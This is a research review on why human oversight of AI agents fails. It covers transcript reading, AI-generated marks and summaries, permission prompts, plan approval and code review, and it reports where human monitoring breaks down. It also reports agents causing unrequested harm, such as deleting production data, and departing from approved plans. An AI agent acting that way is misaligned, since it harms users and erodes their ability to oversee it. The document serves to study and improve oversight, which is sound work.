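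This position paper contains no new data. It cites research on the loss of skill in other kinds of automation, complaints from developers who find reviewing agents dull, and a study that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. These make the argument worth taking seriously, but brain activity during an essay is poor evidence of how well someone will read a transcript after a year of supervising agents. Samir Passi co-authored this paper, the developer interviews and the Data & Society report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they came from separate groups.

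In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. So if using agents erodes programming skill, it should also make people worse at finding an agent's mistakes. But people who had more experience with agents were neither better nor worse at fixing the defects. This counts only slightly against the idea that overseeing agents quickly wears people down, because there were just 36 participants and nobody tested them before they began using agents.

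Even if Mitchell and colleagues are right, complacency would not account for all of the damage. Tired or bored reviewers read less, which lowers the inspection rate. Reviewers who have lost their skill may read every step and still not recognize the bad one, which lowers the noticing rate. The first group needs rest or fewer transcripts, while the second needs practice doing the work themselves.

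People may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because learning needs feedback and a reviewer who misses a fault often never finds out. Mitchell and colleagues respond to the idea that people will adapt by arguing that supervising an agent is harder than judging search results, because the person has to keep track of a long plan while the agent is carrying it out. That is true, but people learn to do hard things, so the lack of feedback is a better reason for doubt. In the coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before they started the next three, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Few people who read transcripts at work get a list of what they missed, though some of the improvement in the experiment may have come from ordinary practice.

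## What changes when an AI summary or warning guides the reader?

Few people will spend four hours reading a 200-step transcript, so an obvious solution is to have another AI model read it first and either write a short summary or mark the steps that look suspicious. The reader then starts from a few claims instead of a long record, and the job becomes part monitoring and part decision support. The reader can now accept a false claim, which is automation bias, or skip everything the tool left out, which is usually complacency.

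A made-up example shows why skipping unmarked steps is so tempting. Suppose one of the 200 steps is harmful, and a tool marks 80% of harmful steps and 5% of harmless ones. It will mark about 11 steps, and only about one mark in 13 will be right. About one in 950 of the unmarked steps will be harmful. With the costs in the earlier example, reading a step is worth the time only if the chance of harm is above one in 600. Without the tool, each step has a one in 200 chance of being harmful, so the engineer should read them all. With the tool, she should read the 11 marked steps and skip the rest, even though she will miss one harmful step in five.

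This may still be worthwhile. In the earlier table, the engineer had a 0.22 chance of catching the fault. If she reads only the marked steps and is otherwise as careful as before, her chance rises to 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.58. But the tool might be worse at spotting an unfamiliar kind of fault. If it marks only 20% of these, her chance falls to 0.14, and she will have no way of knowing, because an unmarked harmful step looks like any other unmarked step. In contrast, when Wickens and colleagues took away an aid's advice, their participants could easily see that it was gone.

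### Compliance and reliance

Research on alarms distinguishes two responses to such a tool, *compliance* (acting when an alarm sounds) and *reliance* (holding back when there is no alarm). The experiment in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) suggested that these might be two separate kinds of trust, and Joachim Meyer developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors.

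If compliance and reliance are separate, false alarms should reduce only compliance and missed faults only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to report when the gauge went out of range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm to help them, one had a perfect alarm, one had an alarm that gave 32 false alarms but missed no faults, and one had an alarm that missed 32 of the 40 faults but gave no false alarms.

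Misses had the predicted effect. Students with the miss-prone alarm tracked the target less well, presumably because they kept checking the gauge, but when the alarm sounded they responded as fast as students with the perfect one. False alarms did more harm. They slowed the response to a genuine alarm from 0.41 to 1.69 seconds, and students whose alarm gave false alarms were worse at detecting faults than students with no alarm. They also tracked the target less well, even during trials when the alarm stayed off. Their alarm never missed a fault, so they could safely have ignored the gauge while it was off, but they had apparently lost trust in the whole system.

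Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. That would be even more true of a marked transcript. A reader who opens a marked step and finds nothing wrong has discovered a false mark, but may never find a fault that the tool missed. Readers will probably have a fairly good idea of how often the marks are wrong but a poor idea of how much the tool misses.

The students agreed with 35% of the false alarms but only 5% of the misses, so they seem to have been much more prone to automation bias than to complacency. This doesn't show that misses are fairly harmless, because the experimenters had told the students which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether they had been right. Four in five faults also went unannounced, so the students had good reason to keep watching the gauge. Someone using a tool that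 catches most faults would have much less reason to watch it.

### Cancers that the aid left unmarked

The closest measured parallel to a marked transcript comes from breast screening. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram where it finds possible signs of cancer. The marks are meant to help a human reader notice these areas. The reader is then supposed to judge what the marks mean and decide whether to recall the patient for more tests.

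In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 readers the mammograms of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. The readers knew the software from an earlier trial in which it had missed roughly 30% of the cancers. This time the researchers chose cases so that it missed 20 of the 30 cancers, either placing no marks or marking only the wrong places. When the readers did surprisingly badly, the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the software.

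| Cases | Correct decisions without CAD | Correct decisions with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, no marks (9 cases) | 46% | 21% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place (11) | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, marked correctly (10) | 90% | 81% |
| No cancer, no marks (18) | 88% | 94% |
| No cancer, with marks (12) | 87% | 92% |

Detection of the unmarked cancers fell by more than half with CAD. Some of these cancers were probably invisible on the films. But when Alberdi and colleagues left out six doubtful cases, readers with CAD still found only 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it. For cancers with marks in the wrong place, the figures became 55% and 67%.

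False marks seem to have had little effect on readers' decisions about women without cancer. Readers with CAD correctly cleared slightly more of these cases than readers without it, even when the software had marked something. But the study was not designed to test false marks.

The two groups of readers may also have differed from the start, because the researchers could not assign them at random. The readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every category, including those whose cancers the software had marked correctly. That 9-point difference wasn't statistically significant, but if it reflects a general reluctance to recall patients, it should be subtracted from the other differences too. The drop for unmarked cancers would then shrink from 25 points to about 16, and the drop for wrongly placed marks from 13 to about 4. By this rough estimate, the evidence of harm from missing marks is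 fairly secure, but the apparent harm from misplaced marks could be mostly a difference between the groups.

The readers had some reason to find an unmarked film reassuring, because the software usually marked something, even on healthy films. But cancers made up at most a quarter of the unmarked cases in the earlier trial's sets and a third in the new set, and the readers do not seem to have noticed the change. Only ten returned a questionnaire afterward, but four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had been more useful.

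Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, avoided the problem of comparing different readers by reanalyzing the earlier trial, in which 50 readers had each seen the same films with and without CAD. The trial had found no significant effect on average. The new analysis looked at the individual areas that readers had marked on the films of women with cancer. With CAD, readers were more likely to mark a cancerous area that the software had marked, and 4.7 percentage points less likely to mark one that it hadn't. This drop is much smaller than the one in the 2004 study, but it comes from a better comparison and a more typical set of cases.

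False marks had more influence in this analysis. Readers were 12.3 points more likely to note a healthy area if the software had marked it, and 4.9 points more likely to judge it suspicious. A correct mark made them only 2.8 points more likely to judge a cancerous area suspicious. So readers often looked at a false mark and rejected it, but false marks still affected them. The analysis also found that in 13.5% of the decisions to recall a woman with cancer, the reader had picked out the wrong area. If the same thing happened in the 2004 study, some of the recalls behind the 53% figure for cancers with misplaced marks may have been lucky ones prompted by a false mark.

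### Did the readers stop looking?

The missed cancers may reflect complacency, with readers assuming that a film without marks was normal and stopping their search too soon. Alberdi and colleagues offer another explanation, that some readers did see something ambiguous but took the lack of a mark as a sign that it was harmless. That would be closer to automation bias, even though the result is an omission error.

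The instructions give this second explanation some support. The researchers told readers to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the software's output. Anyone who did so had finished searching before learning that the software had marked nothing, so the lack of marks could have changed their judgment but not their search. However, nobody recorded whether the readers followed the instruction, and a person who expects a second opinion may search less carefully the first time.

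Alberdi and colleagues (2008) call "complacency" an unfortunate term. They argue that some dependence on the marks may be inevitable when the work is demanding and the software gives so many false marks. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many more cancers readers find where the marks are right. In this trial, the gains and losses were roughly equal.

### Automated comments on code

Programmers now often review code with a language model's comments beside it. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such comments on 29 developers, who completed 72 reviews of small programs. The researchers had planted 48 problems in the programs, ranging from misleading documentation to bugs. The developers worked alone in one condition, and in another they started from a review written by GPT-4 and could delete, change or add comments.

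GPT-4's reviews contained an average of 42% of the planted problems. Developers who started from those reviews ended up with a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked alone. If the first group kept every planted problem GPT-4 had found, they added only about 8 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of the problems it missed. This calculation mixes an average with a median, and the problems GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people too. Still, developers working alone found half of all the planted problems, so one in seven is a low rate. GPT-4 missed, for example, a bug in a number-conversion program that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal.

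The developers with GPT-4's comments spent about as much time as those working without help, but they concentrated on the lines that GPT-4 had commented on. The average review covered about as many lines in both conditions, but the reviews with GPT-4 overlapped more. Together they covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the reviews without it. A team that relies on several reviewers to catch different faults would lose some of that benefit if they all started from the same comments.

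Under the integrated model, this looks like selective attention. It probably wasn't blind acceptance, because the developers saved no time even in a third condition, where they received comments covering every planted problem. Tufano and colleagues say the developers had to interpret each comment and check it against the code.

GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably leave fewer problems unmarked. Reviewers would then have more reason to trust it and less reason to look elsewhere, so they could be even less likely to notice the problems it missed. More recent evidence doesn't settle whether this happens. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Developers acted on many of the automated comments, but they also complained of faulty and irrelevant ones, and the average request took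 longer to close. These results cover only the comments developers received, not faults that had no comment.

Even a label with no warning in it can change how long people look at code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. Some of the code was labeled as written by an AI tool, although people had written all of it. The participants looked at labeled code for longer, by up to 60% when it was complex, but their eye movements suggested that they read it no more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues did not score whether anyone found the faults planted in the code, so the extra time may or may not have helped.

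### Summaries of an agent's work

Nobody seems to have run the mammography comparison on agent transcripts, which would measure how often readers catch the same faults with no tool and with a tool that doesn't mark them. The available studies compare different ways of presenting an agent's run, so they can show which faults a presentation makes easier to see, but not how many faults readers miss because they rely on it.

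In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people checked an agent's finished runs using either a chat record or a diagram of the workflow. Those with the diagram remembered more of the agent's major steps, 94% on average. The diagram helped most when the error was in the structure of the workflow. For example, one agent read a list of existing reviews but never used it to filter out old ones before updating a spreadsheet. This was hard to tell from the spreadsheet alone, but the diagram showed a missing connection between the two steps. The diagram helped less when an agent treated a fictional place on someone's CV as a real location in Europe, because the workflow was correct and the mistake was in the content of a single step.

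A summary of the agent's general approach probably has the same weakness. It also hides more from the reader than marks do, because a marked transcript still shows the unmarked steps. If the summary ends by calling the work correct, the reader also has an overall verdict to resist, like the doctor whose screen showed another model's rating.

Some faults are omissions, so there is no step for a tool to mark. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent had to find every tuna appetizer on a recipe website, and five of the ten completed attempts were wrong. In most of those, the agent never scrolled down to the examples in the appetizer section, although the section's heading was on the screen. A summary could describe everything the agent did without revealing the omission. To catch it, the reader or the tool has to identify what the agent should have looked at.

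The model that writes the summary may also leave out something it could have reported. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested four language models on 64 written radiology cases. Each case described a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The models mentioned the emergency almost every time when told to report all significant findings, but in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, when told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule.

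This test used models on artificial cases, with no human readers, so applying it to transcripts is a guess. But a tool asked to check whether an agent fixed a bug might correctly report that it did, without mentioning that the agent also turned off the backups. The reader could then miss the problem because of how the request was worded, even without being complacent. In a smaller test with 24 cases, Shin had a separate model look for anything important that the first had left out, and it recovered every missing finding.

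## Which failure dominates when a person approves an agent's actions or finished work?

Complacency is probably the bigger danger when an agent asks for permission to run a command, because people get so many of these requests that they stop reading them. When someone approves a plan or a finished piece of code, they usually do some checking first, but many of their checks could never have revealed the fault. Neither "complacency" nor "automation bias" describes that failure very well.

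Approvals can involve both automation bias and complacency. A person who approves an agent's bad proposal makes a commission error, like the pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire warning. A developer answering the hundredth request of the afternoon is also in much the same position as someone watching a gauge that has read normal 99 times.

### Permission prompts

Many coding agents ask for approval before they run a command, edit a file or install a package. These *permission prompts* are meant to prevent damage that a review of the finished code would miss. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the code.

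In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The company took the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove this. Suppose two developers each get 1,000 prompts, five of them for dangerous commands. The first developer reads every prompt and rejects the five dangerous commands, along with 25 harmless ones he doesn't want. The second reads nothing and rejects 30 prompts at random, so she will probably approve all five dangerous commands. Both have an approval rate of 97%. If an agent's commands are nearly all fine, careful reviewers should approve nearly all of them, and Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

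The 39% for plans doesn't help much either, because a plan contains many choices that a developer might disagree with, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to ask for a better one. The rate also varies between products. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, cite a system called HULA, whose users approved 82% of the plans it successfully generated. HULA's plans may have needed fewer changes than Claude Code's, so this doesn't show that its users were less careful.

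Testing whether people catch dangerous commands requires knowing which commands are dangerous. Anthropic therefore ran a coding study in which the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command partway through each session. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The participants were 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor, and they worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior mattered.

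The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

This is a test of the first failure, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. In Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment with a single failure, about half of the people who had several tasks noticed it. The testers did much worse, even though a prompt stops the work until they answer and a faulty gauge doesn't interrupt anyone. Perhaps having to answer doesn't help much when every previous answer has been "yes".

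### Did the testers read the prompts?

The drop from 17% to 5% during the session is the best evidence that many testers had stopped reading. People don't forget in an afternoon what a dangerous command looks like, so the drop seems to come more from testers not inspecting commands than from inspecting them and missing the danger. It may also partly reflect differences between people, since a tester who clicks quickly will reach 50 prompts sooner. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the timing of the dangerous command.

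The low starting point is harder to interpret. Even early in a session, testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands. Some may have read the command without recognizing the danger. Others may have recognized it and not cared, because none of their own code was at risk and their job was to finish a coding study, so approving the command might even have been reasonable. Asking similar people outside a coding session whether the same commands were safe would help separate these explanations. So would recording how long each prompt stayed on the screen.

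The 13.6% could be too low or too high for developers at work. They have more to lose than the testers did, but they have also answered far more than 50 prompts.

Anthropic had a reason to publish a low figure, because it was arguing for switching its product from manual approval to an automated check called auto mode. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same dangerous commands, including all but six of those the testers caught. The difference is big, but the comparison used only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

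The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

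### Is it worth reading every prompt?

Approving a prompt without reading it is complacent only if a sensible person would have read it. In the earlier example, undoing a harmful step took ten hours. If a prompt takes ten seconds to read and reading it reveals any danger, then reading is worth the time whenever more than one command in 3,600 is dangerous. For a transcript step that takes a minute to read, the threshold was one in 600. Skipping prompts is therefore harder to justify than skipping transcript steps.

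But the ten seconds don't include the time lost to the interruption. If a developer is doing something else while the agent works, she might lose a minute of concentration to each prompt, and the threshold goes back to one in 600. Hundreds of prompts a day would then take up hours.

Many developers deal with this by turning off some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written a rule that allowed some commands without asking. Many of these rules were extremely broad. For example, a rule that lets the agent run any Python program lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts turned off.

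A developer who turns off approval prompts replaces hundreds of careless approvals with one deliberate decision. That may be sensible if the agent is working on a disposable copy of the project, but it would be reckless on a live database, no matter how good the agent's record is.

These settings also make the 97% harder to interpret. The remaining prompts are probably less routine than the ones users have turned off, so one might expect people to reject more of them. The people who most wanted to click through everything may also no longer see many prompts.

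Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. One type is a fairly low threshold, since a developer who examines every deletion but lets the agent read anything would meet it, and he could be dividing his attention well. Even so, the result suggests that people who review code carefully can be careless with approval prompts.

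Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Awareness may not be the cause, since heavy users may both approve more actions and hear about more incidents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also reported more approvals without close review.

### Fatigue or habit?

People often call the decline in attention "approval fatigue", but it could also be habit. Rest helps a tired person, but someone in the habit of pressing "yes" may resume it straight after a break. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, which fits habit at least as well as fatigue. In interviews by Felder and colleagues, one developer said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

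Some evidence suggests that checking an AI's work is tiring, although it comes from coding assistants, not from approving an agent's actions. According to a review on the website CHI 2026 map, *When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using the same AI model with working without AI, in a study where 60 people did three Python tasks. The AI made people faster, improved their code and reduced their workload on the task. But stress and fatigue rose from one task to the next, and checking seemed to account for part of the rise.

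Fan and colleagues measured that work with an index based on failures, time until the program first compiled, rewritten code, pauses and switches. The index probably picks up ordinary struggling as well as checking, and pauses are particularly ambiguous. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, people were not typing for 62% of their time on tasks where they fixed a hidden defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. Some of those pauses were presumably the thinking that exposed the defect. A designer who tried to eliminate pauses might make people less tired but worse at catching mistakes.

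*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI help with understanding code increased people's workload, whatever the size of the code or their experience. They still had to understand the code and also compare the AI's explanation with their own. The tasks may explain why Fan and colleagues got a more favorable result, since having an AI write code saves typing as well as thought.

Neither study explains why Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in the session. They may have been tired, but they had also just seen 50 prompts with nothing wrong.

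### Approving a plan

Before changing any code, many agents can write a plan for the developer to approve or revise. A mistake takes little work to correct at this stage. The developer also has only one plan to approve, so habit should matter less than with permission prompts.

Even so, people often review plans quickly. In interviews by Felder and colleagues, six of ten practitioners described skimming plans, limiting their review time or simply approving them. Five had accepted plans that they did not fully understand. One practitioner read at most a page before accepting a plan, and later found that reading a section they had skipped would have saved them 30 minutes during deployment.

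Some of the light plan review was a choice about when to check. One practitioner spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Others accepted a plan because they could easily undo the work. Their plan review alone doesn't justify calling them complacent, although a misunderstanding found only after the code is finished takes more work to fix.

More careful reading would not have caught some faults. One practitioner described a plan that relied on a network connection the company's rules made impossible. The rule was in another team's wiki, and nothing in the plan pointed to it, so only someone who already knew the rule would have caught the mistake.

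*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan approval in an experiment with 248 people. An agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, wrote plans for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card and booking a flight. Three of the plans were flawed. Some participants could edit the plans, some could approve or correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the correct outcome.

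Among participants who could not edit the plans, on average 87% trusted a flawed plan and the same share trusted a good one. Overall, their trust was therefore unrelated to whether the plan was good.

That sounds worse than it was, because some flaws did little damage. The flawed plan for the credit card still led to the correct result in 78% of the fully automatic runs, so trusting it was fairly reasonable. A plan for exchanging currency was a clearer failure. It never worked without editing, because it put two transactions into one step and the agent could perform only one action per step. Between 80% and 89% of those who could not edit it trusted it anyway. The tutorial had explained the rule about steps, but a person could easily overlook this kind of technicality.

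Of the 121 participants who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits raised the success rate for the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but also made the three good plans worse. These participants were already putting in effort, and more effort might not have helped if they couldn't tell which plans needed fixing.

Approving individual actions was more useful in one task, arranging a trip to Japan. The plan was good, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The final result was right in 6% of fully automatic runs and in 22% to 23% of runs where people approved or corrected each action. So some participants caught the bad choice, but most trips still went wrong. To catch it, they had to compare the itinerary with the original request. He and colleagues don't show how many people did this, so one can't tell whether the others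 skipped the comparison or made it and still accepted the itinerary.

Approving a good plan also doesn't guarantee good work. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs by programming agents, in which the agents often departed from the plans they were given.

### Looks fine to me

*Looks Fine to Me*, an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, is the best evidence on where a review of finished work goes wrong. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, and the researchers traced what they had done in each case.

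In each task, the participant asked an agent to write one function for a fitness-club program. The code had to pass automatic checks before the participant could hand it in. Participants were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee correct code. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did some checking beyond what the experiment required. In 35 tasks, they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognized the defect in 30 of those and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways.

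| How the review ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Missed: ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Missed: did only general checks | 23 |
| Missed: checked a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Missed: produced revealing evidence but didn't recognize the defect | 5 |
| Missed: recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed after producing revealing evidence | 26 |
| Fixed another way | 2 |

One task shows the difference between these checks. The function had to calculate how much each member owed from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could rerun the supplied example, or ask the agent to check its work, without learning anything about refunds. Testing a cancelled charge would have been a specific check, but it would have missed the bug because the code handled cancellations correctly. Entering a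 charge and an equal refund would have revealed the bug, because the balance should have been zero.

People who missed a defect usually didn't realize it. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Seeing their results after the first three tasks didn't noticeably improve how well their confidence matched their success in the next three.

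Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. Tasks where people spotted the defect took 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code rather than checking it.

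### Where the defects got through

The earlier formula, inspection × noticing × rejection, shows that the most defects were lost at inspection. If inspection means producing evidence that could reveal the defect, the inspection rate was 35 out of 71 (0.49), compared with 30 out of 35 (0.86) for noticing and 26 out of 30 (0.87) for rejection. The product is 0.37, slightly below the actual success rate of 0.39, because it leaves out two defects that people fixed in other ways.

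Inspection was clearly the weak stage, but few people had skipped it. Only six of the 43 misses came from people who did nothing beyond the required checks. Another 28, about two thirds of the total, came from people who did extra checks that could not reveal the defect.

If inspection is defined to include any extra check, the inspection rate rises to 0.92, and almost all of the losses occur at the noticing stage instead. The faulty line was on the screen the whole time, and someone who read it and saw nothing wrong would have left no trace in the log of tests and messages, so a few of the 28 may have been failures to notice after all.

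Calling these people complacent would stretch the word. They left out the one check that mattered, but that is true of every missed defect, and calling it complacency for that reason is the circular use of the term that Dekker and Hollnagel complained about. Some of the defects were also hard to find. In one task, the agent's code merged two classes if the second started at the moment the first ended. Only one of 12 participants caught this, so it is more natural to blame the difficulty of the task than a lack of vigilance.

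Automation bias better describes some cases, but not most. One participant said that the supplied tests and the required checks had both passed, so "I assumed the solution was correct". He assumed this despite the warning about what the tests and checks covered. Others asked the agent to handle the unusual cases or write the tests. That can work well, but an agent that left refunds out of the code may also leave them out of the tests.

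There was little evidence that people saw a defect and sided with the agent anyway. In five cases, people looked at evidence that revealed the defect but didn't take it in, like the AutoCAMS students who misreported the nitrogen flow. In four others, people recognized the defect but didn't fix it, possibly because they lacked the skill or patience.

In most of the misses, the reviewer failed to work out what could be wrong. Someone checking a gauge knows where to look and what a bad reading looks like, but someone reviewing a new function has to devise a test that would expose a fault without knowing whether there is one. The change between the two rounds fits this account. People did extra checks equally often in both rounds, but they produced revealing evidence in 57% of tasks in the second round, up from 42% in the first, and recognized the defect in 54%, up from 31%. They seem to have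 got better at choosing checks and reading the results, though the rise in revealing evidence was not statistically significant.

These were short functions with planted defects, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. Many more things could be wrong in a large program, so choosing the right check is likely to be harder.

### Reviewing an agent's code at work

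The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often relied on the same kind of evidence as the participants in that experiment. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they would no longer need to look at the code. But all the hidden defects in the experiment passed the checks, so this argument holds only if the tests are perfect.

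The developers read code more closely when more was at stake. One approved every line that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues might make decisions based on his understanding of it. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Dividing attention this way is sensible as long as the prototype doesn't end up in the product unnoticed.

A person can read every line of code without being able to judge it. One developer used an agent to write a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed all the code and the lines "looked legit" to him, but he admitted that he was no judge of Go. Another developer said that he usually had to trust the model when it used a library he didn't know. Dhanorkar and colleagues see this as a sign of automation bias, but these developers may have had no judgment of their own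 to weigh against the agent's output.

One developer gave the same request to two agents and was more confident when they agreed. Comparing answers helps if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but if both misread an ambiguous request the same way, their agreement makes a wrong answer more convincing.

In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people also suggests that thorough reading isn't enough. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. But 99.1% had at some point accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, so nearly all the thorough readers must have too. Some may have started reading thoroughly because of such a bug, and the survey doesn't show how many bugs their reading caught.

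Reviews also have to be repeated. When a developer asks the agent to fix a problem, the agent may change other parts of the code too. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues therefore felt that they had to review everything again after each round. By the third round, a reviewer is mostly reading lines that she has already approved twice, and she can easily miss one that has changed.

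Something similar may happen over months. Felder and colleagues cite evidence that as people see more pull requests written by agents, they approve more of them and leave fewer comments on individual lines. This could be learned carelessness, but the agents may also have improved, or developers may have learned which tasks to give them.

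## Which failure dominates when a person rates a model's answer?

Automation bias is probably the bigger danger when a rater sees an AI model's verdict or suggested label along with the answer. When the rater sees only the answer, most mistakes seem to happen because the task is hard and raters readily believe plausible text. Complacency may become a problem when people rate for hours at a time, but researchers have barely tested this.

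The doctor who missed the wrong dose could see the answer alone, with another model's verdict on it, or with passages that an AI model found in a drug reference. He could approve the wrong dose in all three cases, but only the verdict is a recommendation about how to rate the answer.

### Judging an answer without help

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well people judge a model's output without any indication of whether it is right. Each of the 86 programmers saw ten short functions. Each function came with an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if the function's result breaks some rule. Language models wrote the assertions, and half of them were wrong. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions correctly, but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both.

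One function returned the numbers that two lists had in common, without duplicates. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it correctly returned a single 1, but the incorrect assertion required two. To catch the error, a programmer had to think of a list with a repeated number. In a follow-up study, ten developers thought aloud as they worked, and they often just compared the assertion with the function's documentation, piece by piece.

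The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent, although the 49% alone looks like guessing. They also leaned toward accepting, and accepted five in eight assertions overall. Without that bias, they would have judged about 62% of each kind correctly and still accepted about 38% of the incorrect ones. By this rough estimate, leniency explains about 13 percentage points of the 51% acceptance rate for incorrect assertions, and difficulty explains most of the rest.

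The leniency may have had nothing to do with automation. Programmers might be just as lenient with a colleague's code, and the experiment included no human-written assertions for comparison.

Most of the assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain English, but these comments did not improve accuracy overall. People were less accurate when a comment misdescribed the assertion than when the comment was good. They were also more confident with a misleading comment than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99).

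People may be even worse at judging ordinary chatbot answers. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants gave correct answers an average accuracy rating of 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63, a statistically reliable but tiny difference. Some answers had source or confidence labels, so not everyone was judging only the text.

One possible reason is that language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly. A direct test would give raters the same wrong claim in polished and in clumsy prose.

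### Does it matter who wrote the answer?

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) found that people were less accepting of text when they knew that a machine had written it. This is the opposite of what should happen if raters accepted wrong answers because they trusted machines. The study used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles, along with versions written by GPT-4. The 556 participants compared the passages in pairs and chose the one that better matched the intended style.

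Without labels, people chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time. This fell to 47.8% with correct labels and rose to 61.5% when the researchers swapped the labels, so that GPT-4's text appeared to be Queneau's. People therefore chose the same text almost 14 percentage points more often when it was labeled as a human's.

Part of that difference may be due to Queneau's reputation, because the labels named him. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with more neutral labels, but only with AI models as judges. Literary style is also a matter of taste, and readers may value human authorship for its own sake. People can react quite differently to advice about what to do. In Klingbeil's trust game, only advice labeled as coming from an AI had a significant effect, so a rater could dislike AI prose and still rely on an AI's verdict.

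*Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source labels swayed people more than they swayed language models when judging fallacious arguments. Participants preferred text labeled as written by a human, with or without AI assistance, and overwhelmingly ranked text with no stated source last. Haverals and Martin, however, found that labels moved AI models by 34 points and people by 14, so whether people or models are more susceptible seems to depend on the task.

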